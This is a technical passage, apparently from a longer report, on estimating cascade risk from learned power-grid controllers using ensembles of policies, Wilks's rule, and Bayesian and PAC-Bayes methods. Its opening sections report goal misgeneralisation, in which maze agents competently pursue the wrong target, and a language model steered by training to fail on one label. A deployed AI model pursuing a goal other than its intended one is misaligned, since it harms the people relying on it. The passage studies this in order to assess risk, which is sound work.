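The taxi policies became incompetent in new states, but a policy can also stay competent and head for the wrong target, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned the target's colour rather than its shape.

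In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the line was invisible about half the time at the low resolution the agents received. They built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects, which cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor. That allowed them to train more than 1,000 agents.

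A follow-up experiment began with 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Trained agents reached their target in about four steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. Each agent was then tested in 1,000 new mazes containing two objects, and its preference for an object was measured as the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents navigated as well as before.

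The explanation is that each agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green light, so a yellow line appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find the line in either one, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line, so it heads for the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects and chooses the line, presumably because of its shape. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on which grid the agent happened to learn to use during training.

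This explanation fits much, but not all, of the evidence. In another 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible only in the red grid, on a black background. They expected these agents to agree, but the agents split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain why.

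In their largest experiment, they looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

These agents came from a search through 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and such a search will usually find something. Still, with 1,000 mazes per test, chance should shift a measured preference by only a few percentage points, so strong preferences are real properties of the networks. It is much less certain how common such agents are. One case in 512 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, and an ensemble of ten would almost certainly not have included it.

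### Later experiments

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also studied agents in mazes, but varied the training tasks instead of the seed. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours, with some agents trained on one target and then another, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent had only one seed, so the study does not replicate the earlier result.

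Brown and Young found that behaviour in new situations can be systematic. They gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would reach more often. A model with 57 fitted parameters could also predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history alone. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these mazes. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second target shared no features with the first. Something similar may happen when a grid company retrains a controller with new reward weights, and the old reward would then still affect what the controller does in an emergency. In that case, a modeller could use the training history to rule out some policies that the final reward alone would not rule out.

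Some of the ambiguity about how a policy will behave in new states depends on the training objective, so it helps a modeller to know which objective the vendor used. Standard training maximises the average reward over many environments. An alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, which is the largest gap in any environment between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two in grid-world mazes. Agents trained to maximise average reward pursued wrong goals in new environments. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

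*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on language models that learned to add numbers and were then tested on longer ones. The distribution of accuracy across random seeds had two peaks, because some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others did not. A handful of seeds will often show only the more common outcome. If cascade probabilities are distributed like this, five trained controllers could all look safe even though a substantial minority of training runs produce a dangerous one.

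Further training on familiar cases can make performance on other cases worse. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a small language model trained to imitate a mixture of two characters. One answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they carried label A and wrongly when they carried label B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy there from 38% to 79%, while accuracy on label B fell from 38% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed, but training had selected the character that did well on label A. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, and there is no evidence that ordinary grid training contains one so stark.

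### What an acceptance test can show about cascades

Before a controller goes into service, its owner will probably run an acceptance test, and the easiest scenarios to collect come from normal operation. Let h be the probability that an event takes the grid into a state unlike those in the test, and let g(π) be the probability of a large cascade once the grid is there. If all policies in the ensemble act identically in familiar states, h is the same for all of them, because their simulations are statistically identical until the first unfamiliar state. If large cascades also occur only after such a state, then

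p(π) = h · g(π),

and the between-policy variance is h² times the variance of g(π). Tests in normal operation provide information about h but none about g(π). Suppose h is 0.01 and g(π) ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the ensemble. The cascade probability then ranges from 0.001 to 0.009, and a thousand more normal test runs would leave that ninefold range unchanged.

A vendor who trains twenty networks and installs the one with the best test score probably does not reduce this spread much. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and split the test photographs into two halves. The best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores came mostly from luck with particular photographs. Jordan did find real differences between runs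 when the test data differed from the training data, but Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that performance on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions. A modeller studying emergencies can therefore often treat a network chosen for its scores under normal conditions as a typical draw from the ensemble.

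For many grid controllers, the idling rule described earlier makes a normal test even less informative, because a quiet month mostly tests that rule.

Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from power grids in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*. They trained five controllers independently on a simplified grid with 36 substations. Under normal load, all five survived every run of 3,000 five-minute steps, even with inaccurate load forecasts. Hu and colleagues then made the swings in load 1.4 times as large and tested each controller on the same ten load records, some of which they had already used in the normal test. With accurate load data, 49 of the 50 runs reached the end, so one controller failed in conditions that the other four survived. The average survival time implies that the failed run ended about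 four days into a test of more than ten days.

A single failure is weak evidence of a lasting difference between the controllers, especially if they choose some actions at random. With uncorrected forecasts, five of the 50 runs failed. One bad controller could account for all five failures, or all five controllers could have failed on the same load record. Hu and colleagues averaged over the controllers within each record, which hides the difference. Their simulator also uses a simplified power-flow calculation and does not let the controllers rearrange substations.

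Most of the clearest results come from small tasks whose designers created the ambiguity. The maze tests separate two cues that always appeared together in training, and the taxi tests add jobs beyond the training limit. Practical systems show less divergence. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between seeds on these images than on the standard test images, but far less than in the taxi experiment. A grid controller trained on many simulated outages may also encounter fewer unfamiliar states.

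Grids have cues that usually appear together. The controllers that Hu and colleagues trained receive the loading of every line and the time of day, and heavy loading tends to come at the same hours on normal days. One network might learn to raise a generator's output in response to the loading and another in response to the clock. They would agree on normal days but disagree if an outage overloaded a line at three in the morning. A modeller can check for this by giving each trained network that state as input and comparing their actions. One such check is not enough, because the image classifiers' results on one kind of damage did not reliably predict their results on another.

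## Choosing what to vary in the ensemble and how many policies to train

An ensemble that varies only the random seed leaves out every other uncertainty about the controller's training. Before training any policies, the modeller has to decide which details of that training are uncertain and how uncertain each one is.

### From a list of unknowns to a set of policies

The modeller first lists everything they do not know about how the vendor trained, or will train, the controller. Nuclear engineers make a similar list before they simulate a reactor accident. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) lists 46 uncertain quantities for an accident in which a reactor loses coolant through a small break in a pipe, drawn from safety reports, published studies and experience with the model.

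Each item then needs a probability distribution. In the reactor study, every break size between 3 and 8 inches was equally likely, and the initial pressure in the emergency water tanks followed a bell curve. For a grid controller, a modeller might give PPO a probability of 0.6 and two other algorithms 0.2 each, and let the penalty for redispatch range from half to double the value in a public benchmark. Some items depend on each other. A learning rate that suits one algorithm can stop another from learning, so it makes sense to draw the algorithm first and then settings that suit it.

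Sometimes there is no good basis for a distribution. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, notes that the American rule for loss-of-coolant accidents requires analysts to cover the whole plausible range of break sizes instead of assigning probabilities to them. A modeller who cannot assign probabilities to the algorithms can similarly build a separate ensemble for each one and report the results side by side.

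Drawing one value for every item gives a recipe. The modeller trains a network on that recipe with a fresh seed, applies whatever selection the vendor would apply, and repeats this with a new recipe for the next member. The modeller should train a few recipes with several seeds each, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from the seed. The stored record of each member should include the weights, the hand-written rules, the recipe and the software versions. The rejected networks are also worth keeping, because the modeller can then try a different selection rule without retraining.

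Checking which items affect the result can shorten a long list. Yu and colleagues ran 59 simulations for one configuration of the safety systems and kept the five quantities whose correlation with the outcome exceeded 0.2. With only 59 samples, about one irrelevant quantity in eight would pass by chance. Screening 46 recipe items against the cascade probability p(π) in this way would probably produce several false positives.

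### What each kind of variant represents

| What changes between members | What the modeller does not know |
|---|---|
| Training seed | Which of the networks that one recipe can produce the vendor has or will get |
| Data period | Which years of load, generation and outages the training covers |
| Simulator parameters | Which line limits, delays and protection settings the training simulator assumes |
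| Reward weights | How the vendor balances blackouts against redispatch costs and energy losses |
| Algorithm | Which training method the vendor uses |
| Architecture | The size and type of the network |
| Stopping time | Which saved version from a training run the vendor installs |

A seed-only ensemble is right if the modeller knows everything in the other rows. Otherwise it is too narrow and may be centred on the wrong controller. *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control* (Pochelu, Petiton and Conche, 2022) compared seed-only groups with more varied ones in simulations of a microgrid and an electric motor. Each group averaged the outputs of its four agents into a single action. In the varied groups, every agent had its own randomly drawn settings, including the number of layers (two to eight) and the learning rate (0.0001 to 0.1). Scores varied at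 least as much between seed-only groups as between varied groups, because the agents in a seed-only group shared their settings and a bad draw made all four bad. Similarly, if a modeller guesses the vendor's recipe wrongly, the ensemble's members may agree closely with each other but differ from the vendor's controller.

Wide ranges also have a drawback. Many random recipes produce networks that no vendor would install, and keeping them in the ensemble inflates the cascade probability. The modeller should discard any network that would fail the vendor's acceptance test. Pochelu and colleagues were trying to build better controllers, not to measure uncertainty, but a vendor might well copy their design, in which case each member of the modeller's ensemble has to be a whole group of four agents acting together.

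Many developers already vary simulator parameters within a single training run. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to insert pegs, screw legs onto a table and fit drawers. During training they varied the robot's mass by up to 30% in either direction and its motor delay from zero to two time steps, so every network learned to cope with the whole range. Training each network on one mass drawn from that range would instead produce policies that are each adapted to a single mass. The modeller therefore has to find out which method the vendor uses. If the vendor varies the parameter within each run, the uncertainty is about which range to use. Yin and colleagues did not tune their ranges much, so another team could easily have chosen different ones.

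The stopping time matters because rewards keep fluctuating after a network has learned its task. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), a simulated humanoid robot's average reward peaked at about the 3,000th round of training, dipped, recovered and then stayed within a band until round 20,000. Any version from that band might end up on the real robot. Adding several of them to an ensemble requires no extra training, but versions from the same run share most of their history and are not independent samples. *PAVE* (2026), a robotics paper, applies the same principle to test runs by treating three seeds with 100 trials each as a sample of three, not 300. Ensemble members also share history if the vendor starts from a pretrained network, because new seeds for the final stage don't vary that network's influence.

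### Applying the developer's selection

Developers often train several policies and install one. Yin and colleagues noticed that policies trained with different seeds controlled the arm in quite different ways. Some turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which worked in simulation but needed timing that the real gripper could not reliably achieve. The researchers tested each policy with random noise added to its actions and chose the one that succeeded most often. They report that the success rate under noise correlates well with success on the real robot, but give no figure for the correlation.

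Installing the best of several trained networks can greatly change the policy distribution. Suppose 30% of training runs learn the dropping trick and the developer installs the best of five networks. If the test always ranks droppers below the rest, the developer installs one only when all five networks have learned the trick, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If the developer tests without noise and droppers always score slightly higher, the developer installs one whenever any of the five has learned the trick, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the score is unrelated to the trick, the probability stays at 30%. An ensemble of unselected networks would give 30% in all three cases.

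The modeller therefore needs to know how many candidates the developer compares and how. Practice varies a lot. According to Khor and Weng, developers usually take several networks with high rewards, try them on the real machine and keep one that works. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked 30 seeds by reward in simulation and put the median one on a robot arm. Choosing the median is a fair way to compare training methods, but a vendor who wants the best controller has little reason to do it.

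Khor and Weng propose a more formal rule. It takes the states that a network visits in simulation and makes the bad ones more frequent, up to a limit k on how far the distribution may shift. It then ranks networks by their average result under the worst such shift. When the result is simply failure or no failure, the worst-case failure rate works out at

p + √(k p(1 − p)),

where p is the failure rate in simulation. This increases with p as long as p is below one half, so for rare failures the rule ranks networks in the same order as their simulated failure rates. A modeller can then replace it with the simpler comparison.

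Choosing the network that scores best on a short test mostly selects for luck. In Cowling's robot experiments with 200 demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy network succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and another in 3. A developer would have chosen the first, but it succeeded in only 2 of 10 when Cowling tested it again six days later. The modeller should use a test of the same length as the vendor's, because a longer one would select better networks than the vendor can. The winning network's score is also biased upwards, so estimating its performance fairly requires new test scenarios.

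Copying the selection directly is expensive. If the vendor installs the best of 20 networks, ten members require 200 training runs. A cheaper method is to train one pool of N networks on a single recipe, rank them by the vendor's test and calculate how often each would win if the vendor had drawn k of them at random. The network ranked r wins with probability

C(N − r, k − 1)/C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 100 and k = 20, the top three networks win with probabilities of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. Using these probabilities as weights makes the pool about as informative as nine equally weighted members, whereas dividing it into separate groups of 20 would give only five. If the vendor's selection rule is unknown, it becomes one more item on the list, with its own distribution.

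### Populations trained to be different

The ensembles described so far imitate what a vendor's training would produce. Some researchers instead push policies apart on purpose, to collect many different ways of doing the same task. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a population of policies together. Their method, RePPO, starts from the objective

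S = Σₙ fₙ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢ fⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²).

Here fₙ is the expected return of policy n, and bₙ is a short list of numbers that describes its behaviour, such as the share of time that each of a robot's feet touches the ground. The second sum penalises every pair of good policies that behave alike, and the length ℓ sets how different two policies must be before the penalty fades. In training, the penalty acts as an extra reward for moving away from similar policies. The exact objective sometimes favours making a policy worse to set it apart. This made training very unstable, so the practical version always keeps the full task reward.

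Hedayatian and colleagues compared RePPO with the same code without repulsion, which amounts to a seed-only ensemble. In one test, they used each method to train five populations of eight policies on Seaquest, a video game in which the player steers a submarine. All 40 independently trained policies stayed near the sea floor. Repulsion pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of the five populations trained with it, the best policy stayed just below the surface and scored higher than every independently trained policy.

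On simulated robots, too, the independent policies converged on the same behaviour, as measured by foot contact. Hussing and colleagues found that policies trained with different seeds on similar robots took very different actions. The two results are compatible because foot contact is a much coarser description of behaviour than the action in each state.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) computes the description automatically instead of relying on one chosen by hand. It summarises how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, compresses this summary into a few numbers and divides the possible values into cells. It then searches for policies to fill every cell and keeps the best one it finds for each. The archive can hold thousands of policies. In a simulated walking task, the researchers changed the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot, and the best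 policy in the archive performed better across the range than the best from any of five other methods.

These populations show what a policy could do, but how often a behaviour appears in them is not the probability that a deployed policy will have it. An archive cell holds one policy whether ordinary training would produce its behaviour in every run or in none. If 5% of the cells contain dangerous policies, the chance that a vendor installs one could be almost any value. Similarly, the share of shallow-water policies in a RePPO population depends on ℓ, the behaviour description and the population size. Averaging p(π) over an ordinary ensemble with such policies added would give a number with no clear meaning.

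They are more useful for finding possible failures. For a grid controller, the description might include the number of switching actions per day and the share of time each substation spends split. Suppose the search finds a policy that passes the vendor's acceptance test but has a cascade probability of 0.2. The modeller then knows that the test cannot rule out such a policy, and can design a scenario that would reveal whether the installed controller behaves this way. Estimating how likely such a policy is still requires ordinary training runs.

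Finding no dangerous policy is weaker evidence, because the search varies only the features in the description. Hedayatian and colleagues trained language models to solve mathematics problems, using a description that covered features such as code, formatting and explicit checking. The models ended up differing mostly in how they presented solutions, not in how they reached them. A search over power-grid policies that describes them by switching frequency could miss policies that switch as often as the others but at the wrong substation.

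### How many policies reveal a rare behaviour

Let f be the share of training runs that produce some behaviour. The probability that n independent policies all lack it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a one-in-500 behaviour, about as rare as the odd gem-seeker among the 512 maze agents, ten policies miss it with probability 0.998¹⁰, or 0.98. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the modeller needs

n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f,

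which is about 1,500 policies.

The same formula shows that a small ensemble can't rule out much. If none of ten policies has a particular fault, the fault could still occur in up to 26% of training runs, at 95% confidence. The equivalent limit for shallow-water play, after the 40 independent Seaquest policies, is 7%.

How much a rare policy matters depends on how dangerous it is and how much risk the other policies pose. A one-in-500 policy that turns every disturbance into a cascade adds 0.002 to the average cascade probability. That is a small addition if the other policies average 0.02, but it is nearly all of the risk if they average 0.0001. Without assumptions about unseen policies, the modeller would need about 3,000 policies to show with 95% confidence that the average is below 0.001, even if none of them ever caused a cascade.

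Training that many policies usually takes too long. At the 48-hour limit in the grid benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, training 1,500 policies one after another would take about eight years, and training ten would take 20 days. Yin and colleagues trained each network for 8 to 24 hours on four graphics processors before fine-tuning it. Each trained policy also needs its own cascade simulations, and many of them.

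Ten policies are enough for a rough estimate of the ordinary spread in p(π). If p(π) follows a bell curve across policies, the true standard deviation is between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate from ten policies, at 95% confidence. With five policies the range is 0.6 to 2.9, and with 30 it is 0.8 to 1.3. However, cascade probabilities may be far from a bell curve, and these ranges are too narrow if a few policies account for most of the risk.

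### Wilks's rule

Nuclear safety analysts have a way to limit the upper tail without assuming any particular shape. It goes back to the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 solved a problem from factory quality control. Take N independent results from the same distribution. Each one falls below the distribution's 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ᴺ. The largest therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with probability

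1 − 0.95ᴺ,

which first passes 95% at N = 59.

In 1989 American regulators began to accept realistic simulations of coolant accidents, as long as the operator showed that the reactor had a high probability of staying within its safety limits, which a regulatory guide set at 95%. Mendizábal Sanz recounts that the German company GRS then applied Wilks's method to reactor simulations, and most of the industry followed. The method is attractive partly because 59 runs are enough however many inputs are uncertain. Yu and colleagues, who had 46 uncertain quantities, ran 59 simulations for each of three configurations of the safety systems, or 177 in total.

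For a learned controller, each of the 59 results is the cascade probability of one policy. If the largest is 0.03, the modeller can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the policy distribution has a cascade probability of 0.03 or less, provided the simulations estimate each p(π) accurately. Bounding a higher percentile or raising the confidence level requires more policies. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists sample sizes of 299 for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence and 459 for the same percentile at 99% confidence. The 99.8th percentile at 95% confidence requires about 1,500 policies, as in the one-in-500 calculation.

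The rule puts no limit on how bad the remaining 5% of policies can be. A dangerous behaviour that occurs in 1% of training runs has a 55% chance of being absent from all 59 policies.

The limit also varies widely between samples. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, drew 1,000 sets of 59 numbers from a skewed distribution with a 95th percentile of about 28. The largest number in a set ranged from 22 to 132. About 940 of these maxima exceeded the 95th percentile, close to the 952 that the formula predicts. However, two analysts following the same procedure could report limits that differ severalfold. Pál and Makai also point out that a second set of 59 has an even chance of giving a higher limit than the first.

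Most of this error is on the cautious side. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the rule in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* and got 2.31 for a percentile whose true value was 1.645, an overestimate of 41%. Mendizábal Sanz considers such caution an advantage for a regulator. A modeller who wants a steadier figure can train 93 policies and use the second largest result, which has the same 95% guarantee and is usually closer to the true percentile.

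Pál and Makai prefer to fix an acceptable limit in advance and count how many results stay below it. If a grid company decides that p(π) should not exceed 0.01, it can claim that 95% of the distribution meets that limit only if all of 59 policies meet it, or at least 92 of 93. The count tests the company's limit directly and does not depend on how large the largest result is.

The figure of 59 policies applies to a single output. Pál and Makai warn in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that the formula changes when two or more quantities have limits. A modeller who wants joint limits on the probabilities of losing many lines and of shedding a lot of load needs 93 policies if the largest value of each serves as its limit.

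The policies must also be independent random draws from the policy distribution. Saved versions from one training run do not qualify, and neither do the members of a RePPO population or an AutoQD archive. Latin hypercube sampling, which Yu and colleagues used to spread their 59 samples evenly over each input's range, also breaks the independence assumption behind the exact guarantee. If the vendor installs the best of 20 networks, each draw must be the best of a separate group of 20, so Wilks's rule requires 59 groups, or 1,180 training runs. The weighted pool requires less training, but the 59-policy guarantee does not apply to it.

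## Bayesian posteriors over policies

An ensemble built from guesses about the vendor's training uses no evidence from the controller itself. After a year in service, the controller's records show what it did in thousands of situations, and some members of the ensemble would have acted differently. The modeller can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each policy from these records. This requires knowing how probable the recorded actions are under each policy, and only some kinds of training provide this probability.

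### Where the likelihood comes from

Write θ for the weights of a policy network and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior p(θ) is the probability the modeller assigns to the weights before seeing the data, and the posterior p(θ | D) is the probability afterwards. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a policy with these weights would have produced the data. Dividing the product of the prior and the likelihood by p(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

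Imitation learning has a natural likelihood. Its data are pairs of a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that a demonstrator took there, and the network already outputs a probability for each action. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the demonstrated actions:

p(D | θ) = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ).

Reward maximisation does not define a likelihood, which Bayes' rule requires. If a policy keeps a simulated grid running for 95% of a month, the 95% is the policy's score, not an observation that is more probable under one policy than another. The modeller therefore cannot apply Bayes' rule without adding an assumption that links rewards to probabilities.

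### Posteriors from demonstrations

*Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways to calculate a posterior over policies from demonstrations. The first, a Gaussian process, uses no neural network and assumes that the actions in any set of states follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel function sets how strongly the actions in two states are correlated, and the correlation is usually stronger when the states are similar.

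Suppose the prior has mean zero and variance one, and the only data is one noise-free demonstration of action a₁ in state s₁. In a new state whose kernel value with s₁ is k, the posterior mean is k·a₁ and the posterior variance is 1 − k². With k = 0.9, the policy's action is probably close to a₁, and the variance is 0.19. With k = 0, the posterior is the same as the prior. The calculation is exact, but it becomes slow with many demonstrations, and generic kernels work poorly when the state has many inputs, as in a power grid. This version also suits continuous actions, such as generator output, better than a choice among switching actions.

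The second way is a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The exact posterior is out of reach for a network of useful size. Thakur and colleagues used a method called Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own bell curve and adjusts the means and widths to minimise

−E_q[log p(D | θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

The first term rewards weights that make the demonstrated actions probable, and the second penalises distributions q that move far from the prior. Drawing one value for every weight from the trained q gives one complete policy, so the modeller can draw as many ensemble members as needed from a single training run. In tests on simulated robots and a real pendulum, Thakur and colleagues gave the network a short window of recent states, actions and rewards, because a single state does not reveal hidden properties such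 as the pendulum's mass.

Both methods infer which policy the demonstrator was following, not which network a vendor obtained by training on the demonstrations. Cowling's robot arms, for example, learned from the same recordings of one person but differed in how often they failed to start moving. A posterior calculated from operators' records mainly describes the operators. It describes the installed controller directly only if the controller produced the recorded actions.

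### Substitutes when training maximises a reward

Some researchers use the reward in place of the likelihood. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the Laplace approximation to estimate a posterior over the weights of a policy built on a diffusion model, which produces actions by removing noise from random numbers. The approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so a sharply curved loss gives a narrow posterior.

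This works if the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood times a prior, and Bui and colleagues point out that the usual diffusion loss may not be one. They apply the approximation to a different loss instead:

−E[Q(s, a) log π(a | s, θ)] − log p(θ).

It is an imitation loss that weights each action by its estimated future reward Q. The result has the form of a posterior, but its width depends on the units of the reward. With their flat prior, doubling every reward leaves the best weights unchanged and halves the variance around them. That may not matter for their purpose, deciding when an agent should explore, but it would make the between-policy variance in a cascade study arbitrary.

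A second substitute appears in the work of Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees*. They choose a distribution over controllers proportional to

p(θ) exp(−λ L(θ)),

where L(θ) is the controller's average cost over s recorded disturbances. The exponential takes the place of the likelihood, and λ determines how quickly a controller loses weight as its cost rises. They set λ = √(8s ln(1/δ))/C, where C is the largest possible cost and δ is an accepted chance of error. With 30 disturbances, δ = 0.1 and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, λ is 23.5. A controller whose average cost is 0.1 higher than another's then gets about a tenth of its weight.

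In a test with two simulated robots that had to pass through a narrow gap without colliding, a controller drawn from this distribution collided in 5.0% of 500 new trials, compared with 5.8% for one trained only to minimise the average cost. The difference, 25 collisions against 29, could easily be chance.

Using the formula to describe which controller a vendor has installed assumes that vendors are more likely to end up with controllers that score well on the modeller's own cost. This is plausible if the vendor optimises the same cost. But λ then measures how thoroughly the vendor optimised, and a value chosen to tighten a mathematical guarantee has no particular connection with how thorough the vendor was.

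### Posteriors over the environment

The likelihood can also apply to the simulator. A record of the grid's state before and after an action has a probability under each candidate model of the grid, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior over models. The modeller draws several models from this posterior and trains one policy on each, and these policies form the ensemble. If outage records leave it unclear whether protection relays wait one second or three, some policies will be trained with a one-second delay and others with a three-second delay.

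This ensemble represents uncertainty about a controller whose vendor fitted the training simulator to similar records. It doesn't cover the other unknowns in the training recipe, and each policy still needs its own seed. The modeller should also test each policy in models other than the one it was trained in, because a policy tends to do best in its own model and the real grid will match at most one of them.

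*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, but trains a single policy on predictions from all the sampled models. The method starts with equal weights on an ensemble of learned models and multiplies each weight by exp(−βF), where F is the mean squared difference between the critic's current value for an action and the value implied by the model's prediction of what follows. A model therefore gains weight when these values are close, whether or not it predicts the recorded transitions well. The paper reports strong results on standard benchmarks, so this may be a good way to train a controller, but weights based on the recorded transitions make more sense for estimating which simulator a vendor used.

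### PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes theory, short for "probably approximately correct", borrows the words prior and posterior but does not require Bayes' rule. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots. They begin with a prior P₀ over policies, fixed before anyone sees the data. They then test the policies in N environments drawn independently from some unknown distribution and choose a new distribution P in any way they like. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

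C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √{[KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)}.

Here C(P) is the expected cost in new environments when the policy comes from P, and Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the N environments already tested. The KL term grows as P moves away from the prior, which compensates for having chosen P after seeing the results. The bound holds for any prior, but a poor prior makes it loose.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders using one of 50 steering rules, with a cost of 1 for a collision. Majumdar and colleagues gave the rules equal prior weight and chose P to minimize the bound. With 100 training environments, a slightly tighter version of the bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 0.178 with 99% confidence, while the true rate was about 0.087. With 10,000 environments, the guaranteed maximum was 0.096 and the true rate was 0.083.

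Cascades would need far more tests because the probabilities are much smaller. If no policy causes a cascade in any of N events, the tighter version gives a bound of roughly [KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N. Getting this below 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 8,200 events if P equals the prior, and about 12,300 if P puts all its weight on one of 50 equally likely policies. A single policy chosen in advance needs only about 3,000 events without a cascade. The extra events are needed because the bound holds for every possible choice of P at once. A modeller who can easily simulate new storms can avoid them by choosing P first and then testing it on fresh storms.

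The bound also covers only the average over P, so it does not rule out one dangerous policy among nine safe ones. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues therefore use a version for a single controller drawn from P, which replaces the KL term with the logarithm of the ratio of that controller's probability under P to its probability under P₀. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the data and the draw together, so a dangerous controller whose probability is below δ can still violate it.

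Both versions assume that future environments follow the same distribution as the tested ones. Majumdar and colleagues relax this by allowing the distribution to shift by up to a specified KL divergence. In another obstacle course, where the vehicle faced larger obstacles than in training, the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate, computed from 1,000 environments, was 0.238, and the true rate was about 0.080. A grid company would have to guess in advance how far next decade's storms could differ from its records, and the guarantee would depend on that guess.

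Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*, remove the limit on costs. They consider machines from one production line whose properties vary from unit to unit, with a cost that grows as the square of the deviation from a target. In simulations, their controllers performed about as well as the best possible controller for a known system. However, the guarantee can become very loose over long periods because part of it grows as ρ²ᵀ, where ρ is a cautious estimate of how much a deviation can grow in one step and T is the number of steps. With ρ = 1.1 and 50 steps, this factor is about 14,000. A cascade study usually doesn't need this extension, because its cost is 1 if an event exceeds the chosen size and 0 otherwise.

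### What a deep ensemble approximates

Machine-learning researchers call an ensemble of neural networks that differ only in their random seed a deep ensemble, and often describe it as an approximate Bayesian posterior. For example, *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) treats five networks trained to imitate a drone's flight commands as five samples from the posterior over the controller's weights.

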